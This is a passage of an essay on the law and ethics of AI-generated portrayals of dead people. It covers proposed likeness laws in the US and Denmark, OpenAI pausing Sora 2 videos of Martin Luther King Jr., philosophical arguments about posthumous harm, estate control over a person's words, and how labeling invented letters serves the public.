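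Like California's law, the bill exempts historical and biographical portrayals that include some fictionalisation. The exemption doesn't apply if a replica creates the false impression that the person took part in the recording, even if nobody intended that. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to protecting the factual record. But the bill defines a replica as a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, so it doesn't cover an invented letter in plain text. The bill also shields the makers of general-purpose tools from liability for replicas that other people publish.

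The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June, replacing the original text with an amended one, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so it is still not law. Civil liberties groups also oppose it. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real harms to privacy.

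An earlier draft of Denmark's likeness law protected people for 50 years after death, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, expected the law to take effect in July 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce a bill until 8 October and hopes it will apply from the new year. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) explains that the bill would ban sharing realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent and require platforms to remove them quickly. Satire would stay legal, and the courts would decide what counts as satire. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) adds that satire, parody and social criticism lose their exemption if they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. An invented scene from the eighteenth century would rarely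 be that dangerous.

### The Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 and an app for sharing the results on 30 September 2025. Living users could record their face and voice and choose who else could put them in a video, a feature the app called a "cameo", but dead people could not give or refuse permission. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* reports that users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police, saying crude or racist things, and swearing during one of his most famous speeches.

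Zelda Williams, whose father was the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of him. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice agreed with her and wrote, "Please stop." On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced in a joint statement that the company had paused depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Munshi (2025) points out in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* that the likenesses of other famous historical figures remained available.

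OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Estates and authorised representatives could ask the company to keep a person out of Sora cameos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would distinguish public figures from historical ones. Bernice King did not accept that free speech was at stake in many of the videos, writing, "They were foolishness."

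The two principles in the statement conflict, and OpenAI sided with the family. If families have the final say, the interest in free speech counts only when they don't object. A private company can adopt that rule for a video app, since the First Amendment restricts only the government. Munshi adds that a law imposing the same rule would have to deal with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that falsity alone doesn't remove speech from constitutional protection. The same rule for books would let a family veto any novel about a relative.

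The opt-out also worked only for dead people who had someone to request it. King has a well-organised estate with lawyers, but a dead person whose family had never heard of Sora could still be depicted by default.

The dispute was about likeness and dignity, not accuracy. OpenAI and the estate called the videos "disrespectful". Few people would cite a video of King robbing a grocery store as evidence of what he did. A respectful video of him giving a speech he never gave might have offended nobody, but it would be far more likely to be shown in a classroom as real footage.

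Sora has since closed for reasons unrelated to King. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut it down in March because it used too much computing power, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that it might return. According to a summary of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a film-tools startup but hadn't settled the terms. It isn't clear whether estates' requests would carry over to a new owner. The opt-out applied to cameos, so it gave the King estate no control over an invented King speech that a user asks ChatGPT to write.

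### Whether the dead can be wronged

Bernice King and Zelda Williams were plainly distressed. It is harder to say whether anyone also wronged their fathers, because both men were dead. The American philosophers Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), and George Pitcher, in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), argued that the dead can be wronged.

Feinberg began with the example of a living woman about whom people in a distant town believe a vicious lie. She never hears of it or suffers any consequence, but Feinberg thought the lie still harms her because it defeats her interest in her good name. If she can be harmed without feeling anything, death makes less difference than it seems to. People care about their reputations, their children and their life's work, and events after they die can still fulfil or defeat those interests.

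Pitcher argued that we can't harm a corpse but can wrong the person who was once alive. This doesn't require causes to work backwards in time. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, Pitcher pointed out that if the world were destroyed during the next presidency, it would already be true of Reagan in office that he was the second-to-last president. Later events would make that true without changing anything that happened to him. Similarly, slandering someone after their death can make it true that, while alive, they were a person whose good name would not last.

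The main objection comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. On this view, nobody is left to harm by the time of the slander. Pitcher answers by locating the harm in the person's lifetime, but this oddly implies that a novel published today would mean Adams was already worse off in 1776, on a day when he felt triumphant and nothing was going wrong. Being the second-to-last president would be only a fact about Reagan, and critics doubt that such a fact can make a life go worse. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that people's strong feelings about the dead can be explained without supposing that the dead are harmed.

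The objection is serious, but people who reject posthumous harm can still think it wrong to lie about the dead because of the lie's effect on the living. People who accept posthumous harm must ask what the particular person cared about, and for Adams there is good evidence. He complained in 1790 that history would give Franklin and George Washington all the credit, and in 1819 he supplied the full texts of his letters of 3 July after newspapers had garbled them. He evidently wanted posterity to quote him correctly. An invented letter would go against that wish only if it lacked a plain label and passed as his, and even then only slightly if all it added was a missed supper.

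### Heirs and the public

The dead person, the living relatives and the public have separate claims, which can conflict. Relatives' distress is real whether or not the dead can be harmed, but it weakens over the generations. The public's interest in knowing what happened doesn't weaken in the same way, and false documents become harder to expose once the witnesses have died. Labeling a work as fiction mostly meets the public's claim, but it does much less for a daughter who sees her father portrayed stealing groceries.

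Giving control to the estate is a reasonable way to protect relatives but a poor way to protect accuracy, as King's case shows. The foundation that built his memorial in Washington paid a company run by his family about $800,000 to use his words and image, yet the monument still misquoted him. The inscription read, "I was a drum major for justice, peace and righteousness". King had said that *if* people wanted to call him a drum major, they should say he was one for justice. The shortened version turned a modest remark into a boast, and workers removed it in 2013.

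An estate's control over a person's words can force writers to invent new ones. When Ava DuVernay directed *Selma*, a 2014 film about Martin Luther King Jr.'s voting rights campaign, the film rights to his speeches belonged to another project. Audiences instead heard speeches that DuVernay wrote to resemble his.

Some heirs try to control what is written about their relatives. James Joyce's grandson Stephen announced in 1988 that he had destroyed letters from Joyce's daughter, Lucia. Carol Shloss later cut material from a biography of Lucia after the estate threatened to sue over copyright. She had to sue the estate before she could publish the cut material. In Russia, Stalin's grandson sued a newspaper for calling his grandfather a "bloodthirsty cannibal", but lost there and at the European Court of Human Rights.

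Families can also do a lot to keep the record accurate. Coretta Scott King, Martin Luther King Jr.'s widow, started the project that publishes his papers and chose the historian Clayborne Carson to run it. Carson's staff found that her husband had plagiarised parts of his doctoral dissertation, and they published the finding. An estate that opens its archive to independent scholars gives readers a way to check invented quotations, which a veto over new portrayals does not.

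### Adams, King and someone who died last year

The comparison is clearest with an ordinary person, such as a shopkeeper who died last year and was never famous.

| | John Adams | Martin Luther King Jr. | The shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation claim for the family | None | None | None |
| Right of publicity | None | Yes, in Georgia | Often none, because the name had no commercial value |
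| People who remember them | None | Children and former colleagues | Family, friends and customers |
| Genuine sources | Many, in print and online | Many, some under copyright | A few private papers |
| Main danger of an invented letter | It passes as real | It passes as real or degrades him | It hurts the family or becomes the only account |

American law protects the famous dead most and often gives very little protection to an obscure person, such as a shopkeeper, whose relatives are the most likely to be hurt. The NO FAKES bill and Denmark's proposal would narrow this gap for voices and faces, but neither would cover a made-up confession in the shopkeeper's name unless someone turned it into a recording or video. Anthropic's rule about "public figures" wouldn't cover the confession either.

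When writing about Adams, a model needs to consider only the public, and clearly labeling the letter as fiction deals with most of the problem. With King, it should also consider whether a scene humiliates him for no purpose, since his children may see it. A novel can still criticize him. His plagiarism is documented, and a novelist could build a scene around it even if his family would hate it.

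With the shopkeeper, much depends on who is asking. A stranger who wants an invented confession to an affair could cause great pain, and few people could disprove the confession. But a grieving daughter might want the goodbye letter her father never had time to write. She knows it is invented, and it may comfort her. If she keeps it with his real letters, a grandchild could find it in fifty years with nobody left to ask, so the model should still add a line on the page itself saying when the letter was written and that he didn't write it.
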